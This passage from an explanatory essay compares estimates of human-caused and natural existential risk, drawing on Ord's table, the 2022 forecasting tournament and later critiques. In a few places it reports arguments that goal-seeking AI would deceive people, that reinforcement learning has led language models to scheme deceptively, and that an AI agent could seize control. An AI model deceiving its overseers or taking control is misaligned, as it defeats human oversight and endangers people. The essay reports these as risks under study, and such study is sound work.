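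These rows also leave out indirect effects, such as a great-power war making other catastrophes more likely. According to Aird's database, Ord thinks about a tenth of all existential risk this century would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. That is about 1.7 percentage points, or 17 times the risk in the nuclear row.

### Unforeseen and other risks

Ord's 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks cannot, by definition, rest on a known mechanism, so he argues from history. People asked 50 or 100 years ago to name the greatest risks of the coming century would have struggled to predict the ones that worry him now. When Wiblin and colleagues asked about the figure, he admitted he was less able to explain why it wasn't higher. The history justifies some allowance for surprises, but it isn't enough to determine whether 1 in 30 is a better choice than 1 in 300.

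Ord puts "other anthropogenic risks" at 1 in 50, a category that covers dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Nanotechnology, which headed Bostrom's list of bangs in 2002, is only one of the five dangers that make up this 2%. Aliens are an odd inclusion, since Bostrom had treated hostile extraterrestrials as an exception to his claim that the biggest risks are human-caused.

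Aird was surprised that Ord rated the risks in these two rows at 33 and 20 times that of nuclear war. He also suspected that 1 in 1,000 was too high for "other environmental damage", which includes overpopulation, resource shortages and biodiversity loss, though he said he had no real argument for this.

### What the thousandfold gap depends on

If the risks are independent, we can combine them by multiplying the chances of avoiding each one. For the eight human-caused rows, that gives:

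0.999³ × 0.9999 × (29/30)² × 0.9 × 0.98 ≈ 0.822

The combined risk is therefore about 17.8%, which Ord's table gives as 1 in 6. The risks are not independent, since a great-power war could raise several of them at once, but this makes little difference. Adding the risks together, which ignores any overlap, gives only 19%.

One in six is about 1,700 times the natural total of 1 in 10,000. Removing rows shows where the gap comes from:

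| Human-caused rows included | Combined risk per century | Multiple of natural total |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 17.8% | about 1,800 |
| All except AI | 8.7% | about 870 |
| All except AI and engineered pandemics | 5.6% | about 560 |
| Unforeseen and other risks only | 5.3% | about 530 |
| Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage only | 0.3% | about 30 |

AI is the largest single risk, but even without it, human-caused risk is still nearly 900 times natural risk. The two allowances for unforeseen and other human-caused risks would produce a 500-fold gap by themselves, although Ord has less specific evidence for them than for nuclear war. The gap falls to about 30-fold only if we leave out every row that depends mainly on future technology or unknown dangers. Ord writes, in a passage Fodor quotes, that the total depends heavily on his figures for the few largest risks,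 which are also some of the most poorly understood.

The ranking holds within the margin of error in Ord's caption. If every human-caused estimate is three times too high and the natural total is three times too low, human-caused risk is still about 200 times greater. Larger errors are possible, especially if the same habit of thought has inflated several estimates.

The natural total is also open to question. It comes almost entirely from supervolcanoes, and, as Baum pointed out, humanity's survival record puts a much looser limit on the risk of collapse than on the risk of extinction. Ord puts the limit for collapse at about 2% per century. If natural existential risk were that high, the ratio of human-caused to natural risk would fall to about nine to one. But 2% is an upper limit, and Ord doubts that a collapse would usually be permanent, because civilization has arisen independently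 more than five times.

Ord's treatment of uncertainty also affects the size of the gap. For a poorly understood threat, he averages the risks he considers plausible. Someone who thinks a 1% risk and a 19% risk equally likely would estimate 10%, even though further research might lower the estimate to 1%. When Koehler asked whether he rated threats higher because they were unprecedented, he agreed there was a strong connection, mainly because a long record can show that a risk is low.

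Koehler objected that on this approach people should worry most about whatever they know least about. Ord agreed that ignorance alone isn't enough reason to worry. He would be much less concerned about AI without the analogy to human intelligence and the argument that a goal-seeking machine would have reasons to deceive people. But he rejected the sceptical habit of starting with a tiny probability and demanding proof before raising it. A reader who starts with a tiny probability could accept all of Ord's evidence and still arrive at a far smaller estimate than his.

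### Ord's revisions since 2020

In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reviewed four of the largest risks. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen. Emissions were heading for a path between the lower two of four standard scenarios, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had narrowed its likely range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Both changes made extreme warming less likely, and most of the existential risk had come from those extreme cases.

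Nuclear risk had risen. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought the nuclear powers closer to war, and Ord expected stockpiles to start growing after decades of decline. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had also withdrawn from the field.

Developments on pandemics were mixed. Covid had exposed weak institutions, and governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. But several vaccines were ready within a year, when the previous record for developing one was ten years. Developments in AI were also mixed, because companies were racing one another but governments had begun to take the danger seriously.

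Ord gave no new numbers, because he had rounded most of his original estimates to the nearest factor of ten and none had changed by that much. His firmest revisions concern risks that barely affect the total. Tripling the nuclear estimate, for example, would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the combined risk.

At the time of the 2024 review, New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was due to expire and could not be renewed again. It ended in February 2026. One reason Ord's nuclear estimate was low is that there is no known way for current arsenals to cause extinction, and that reason weakens if arsenals grow much larger.

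Ord also said in 2024 that language models, the systems behind chatbots, were not inherently agents, which are systems that pursue goals. The scenario in his book, in which an AI agent seizes control, therefore did not directly apply to them, though he expected people to build agents from them. Leading models now routinely work as agents. In the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord discussed how reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, had led language models to seek goals and even to scheme deceptively.

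That weakens one of his reasons for thinking AI had become safer since the book. Another reason was that language models learn a great deal about human values from the text they read, unlike the game-playing systems that led the field when he wrote the book. But even in 2024, he thought the remaining challenge was to make them care about those values.

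## Whether other estimates show the same gap

Ord's table is one person's judgement, so it matters whether others who estimate both kinds of risk find a similar gap. The ratio of human-caused to natural risk is a better test than the totals, because a forecaster who is gloomy about everything raises both estimates, and a shorter time horizon lowers both by about the same proportion.

Few sources estimate both human-caused and natural existential risk. The most complete is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

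### The 2022 tournament

The tournament's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records in short-range forecasting contests, and 80 experts, whom the institute recruited from research labs, universities and organisations that work on existential risk. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, participants first made forecasts alone and then debated in groups of their own type. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second debate.

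The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's view. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the institute rewarded participants for persuasive explanations and for predicting what other participants would forecast.

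The tournament covered extinction, defined as a fall in the population below 5,000, and catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The medians for each cause come from a write-up of the AI results by Hadshar and the institute, Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and a blog post, *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023).

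| Cause, by 2100 | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 4% | 8% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.85% |
| Other natural causes | 0.0043% | at most 0.09% | 0.05% | 0.09% |
| **Human-caused to natural** | **76 to 1** | **at least 45 to 1** | **7 to 1** | **24 to 1** |

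The ratios are rough because they come from adding medians. The experts' 0.09% estimate for a natural catastrophe serves as a ceiling on natural extinction, since almost anything that wiped out humanity would also count as a catastrophe. If the experts thought, as the superforecasters did, that extinction was about a twelfth as likely as catastrophe, their ratio would be roughly 250 to 1.

Ord's figures for the same causes put human-caused risk at about 670 times natural risk. The superforecasters' ratio is much lower, mainly because their estimate of human-caused risk is 29 times lower than his, while their estimate of natural risk is only about three times lower. Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risk. That is roughly true of nuclear and natural risk, but Ord rates the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war,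 and the superforecasters rate it at only five times.

Natural disease matters much more in the superforecasters' estimates than in Ord's table. Counting it as human-caused, as he does, raises their extinction ratio from 76 to about 108. It raises their catastrophe ratio much more, from 7 to nearly 160, because they thought a natural pandemic could plausibly kill a tenth of humanity but was very unlikely to kill everyone.

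### How far to trust the tournament

The experts were not a neutral sample, since about 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where Bostrom's and Ord's arguments are well known. The experts' 1% estimate for engineered pathogens is the median of seven people's answers. Superforecasters have a better claim to accuracy, but it is based on questions that resolved within about two years.

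The participants who best predicted other people's answers also gave lower risk estimates. Among superforecasters, the top fifth on this measure had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI. Hadshar warns against reading too much into this, because the superforecasters did better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often talk to one another.

The choice of average can matter as much as the choice of group. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, pooled all the participants and calculated annual risks. By his medians, extinction from AI is about 200 times as likely as extinction from natural causes other than disease, but by his means it is only 14 times as likely. The highest answer on natural causes is equivalent to a 50% chance of extinction by 2100 and accounts for about two-thirds of the mean for those causes. Without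 that answer, the means would make extinction from AI more than 40 times as likely, so the median is the better guide.

The forecasts are also old, since participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% if AI that could cheaply replace all human labour arrived by 2070. A reader who now thinks such AI is very likely by 2070 could replace the original 0.38% with 1%, which would raise the superforecasters' ratio from 76 to about 180.

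### Newer figures

Most newer estimates cover AI alone. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up with 22 people chosen for their opposing views. The concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics at 0.1%. The sceptics' figure is still ten times Ord's estimate for all natural risk.

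The two groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of outcomes, including disasters in which AI halved the population and left survivors much worse off. The concerned group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Both groups also thought AI was about 90% likely to outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing, which matters a great deal for a ranking that covers one century.

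Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects more recent estimates of the chance of "doom" from AI, including 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These figures don't give a ratio of AI risk to natural risk, because none comes with an estimate of natural risk and "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or loss of control. Hinton called such numbers a wild guess.

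### Why extinction and existential catastrophe must stay separate

The ratio of Ord's one in six to the superforecasters' 0.0043% for natural extinction, nearly 4,000 to 1, is meaningless because Ord's figure also includes permanent collapse and dystopia.

Including outcomes with survivors could raise or lower the true ratio of human-caused to natural risk. It adds cases in which AI takes control but keeps people alive, which raises the human-caused risk. It also adds natural disasters that permanently end civilization. Humanity's survival record limits the probability of these disasters only loosely, so the natural risk might rise too.

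In *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, Grilo (2022) compared Ord's estimates of existential risk with estimates of extinction risk derived from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Metaculus users had estimated the chance that various catastrophes would kill at least 10% or 95% of people this century. Grilo multiplied these chances by guesses, mostly from the researcher Luisa Rodriguez, about how likely the survivors were to die out.

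| Cause | Grilo: extinction this century | Ord: existential catastrophe, next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.84% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 0.30% | 0.1% |
| Synthetic biology or engineered pandemics | 0.22% | 3.3% |
| Climate change | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Every extinction is an existential catastrophe, so if Ord and Grilo agreed about the risks, Ord's figures for existential catastrophe should be at least as large as Grilo's for extinction. Ord's figure for AI is larger, which may be partly because he believes AI could take over and keep humans alive. But his figure for nuclear war is a third of Grilo's. The difference in definitions can't explain that, so the two must disagree about nuclear war itself.

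A weakness of Grilo's nuclear figure, though, is that he assumed the chance of extinction rises in a straight line from zero as deaths increase. As a result, about 18% of the nuclear total comes from cases in which fewer than 10% of people die. The Metaculus forecasts were also inconsistent, since users gave AI a 7.2% chance of killing more than 95% of humanity but gave all causes together only 4.2%.

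Grilo did not list natural risk separately. The human-caused risks he named, including nanotechnology, add up to about 3.6%. That is roughly 310 times the upper limit on natural extinction risk inferred from the survival of the genus *Homo*, or 31 times the looser limit from *Homo sapiens* alone.

### How strong the evidence is for each threat

Agreement among forecasters would mean more if they had good evidence. In a 2025 review of human extinction risks, published in *Cambridge Prisms: Extinction*, ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes from fairly robust data that natural threats are extremely unlikely to cause extinction. The risk from human-caused threats is far more uncertain.

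He finds no convincing route to extinction for several of these risks. Pollution, soil loss and deforestation could weaken civilization, but a direct link to extinction looks implausible. The direct risk from climate change appears very low, although some researchers argue that scientists have neglected the worst cases. He thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it could kill billions through famine. Climate modellers disagree about how much soot the fires would produce. He knows of no credible work describing how a natural pandemic could cause extinction by itself.

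The evidence is different for engineered organisms and AI. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. Such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers loss of control over highly capable AI the scenario most directly linked to extinction. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad. This shows how widespread the worry is among people who know the technology, but it is still opinion.

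The review gives the ranking only qualified support. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks technologies nobody has yet developed plausibly pose the greatest direct risk, but calls Ord's figures partly guesswork.

### The sceptical case

Killing everyone would be extraordinarily hard because people live on every continent, in deserts, on remote islands and in the Arctic, and a few thousand survivors might be enough to continue the species. A pathogen would have to reach nearly everyone and kill nearly all it reached. Tournament participants who doubted that AI would cause extinction similarly argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort of hunting them down. In a 2025 study of AI and extinction, RAND, an American research organisation, said that plausible routes to killing everyone are hard to specify, a point sceptics can use.

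The philosopher David Thorstad argues in a series of essays, *Exaggerating the risks*, that Ord's estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high. The tournament gives some support to his doubts about pandemics. Williams reports that the biorisk experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar forecasts for laboratory leaks and biological attacks. The median expert expected no biological attack to kill more than 100,000 people by 2050. Yet the experts put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 at 1%, a hundred times the superforecasters' figure. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to the steps that would lead to extinction, or that the experts were considering other routes, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

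Large estimates may also partly reflect the format in which people are asked to answer. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for odds rather than percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity on its announcement, thought the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants. But Karger said in his interview with Luisa Rodriguez that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

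The usual reply is that an unprecedented risk has no past frequency to measure, so low estimates also rest on judgement. For example, Grilo's 2022 figure for nuclear extinction comes to about 1 in 26,000 per year. By 2024 his estimate was about 1 in 170 billion per year, more than six million times lower, although no new record of nuclear wars had appeared in between. Several tournament participants gave extinction from AI a probability of exactly zero, and Grilo excluded those answers as unreasonable.

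Most of these criticisms shrink the gap without reversing the ranking. If Thorstad is right and we remove Ord's estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics entirely, human-caused risk is still about 15%, or 1,500 times natural risk. If we also remove AI and Ord's allowances for "unforeseen" and "other" risks, human-caused risk is still about 20 times natural risk.

Grilo's 2024 estimate reverses the ranking for nuclear extinction, which it puts far below natural risk. To reverse the overall ranking, someone would need to be similarly confident about every human-caused threat. Using Ord's total for natural risk, they would have to be at least 99.99% sure that no human-caused existential catastrophe will happen in the next hundred years, including one from technology that doesn't exist yet. Counting only extinction also lowers natural risk, because supervolcanoes make up nearly all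 of Ord's natural total and volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could cause extinction.

### From the size of a risk to priorities

Even a secure ranking of the risks would not settle where to spend money. Aird points out in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* that Ord's figures concern the scale of each risk, not how easy it is to reduce or how many people already work on it. Hadshar notes that a risk's size makes no difference to what people should do if nothing can be done about it.

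The tournament participants seem to have reasoned along these lines. Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers, although the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. But the superforecasters put nuclear war first in their final answer when asked how to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything on these risks. Hadshar suggests they thought AI was underfunded at the time, even though it deserved less in total than nuclear war.

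Asteroids are the best example of a small risk that is cheap to reduce. Astronomers have tracked about 95% of those more than 1 km across, and a telescope survey doesn't require rival governments to trust each other. But on Ord's figures, eliminating asteroid risk would do only as much good as cutting AI risk by one part in 100,000. Asteroid work can still be the better use of a particular grant, but only if it is very cheap or if nobody knows how to reduce AI risk by even that much.

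The size of the gap matters more for supervolcanoes. Suppose that better food reserves could remove a tenth of the 1 in 10,000 risk that Ord estimates. That would reduce risk by as much as cutting his AI estimate by one part in 10,000, or the superforecasters' AI estimate by one part in 380. The reserves would also feed people after a nuclear war, so their value doesn't depend only on the natural risk.
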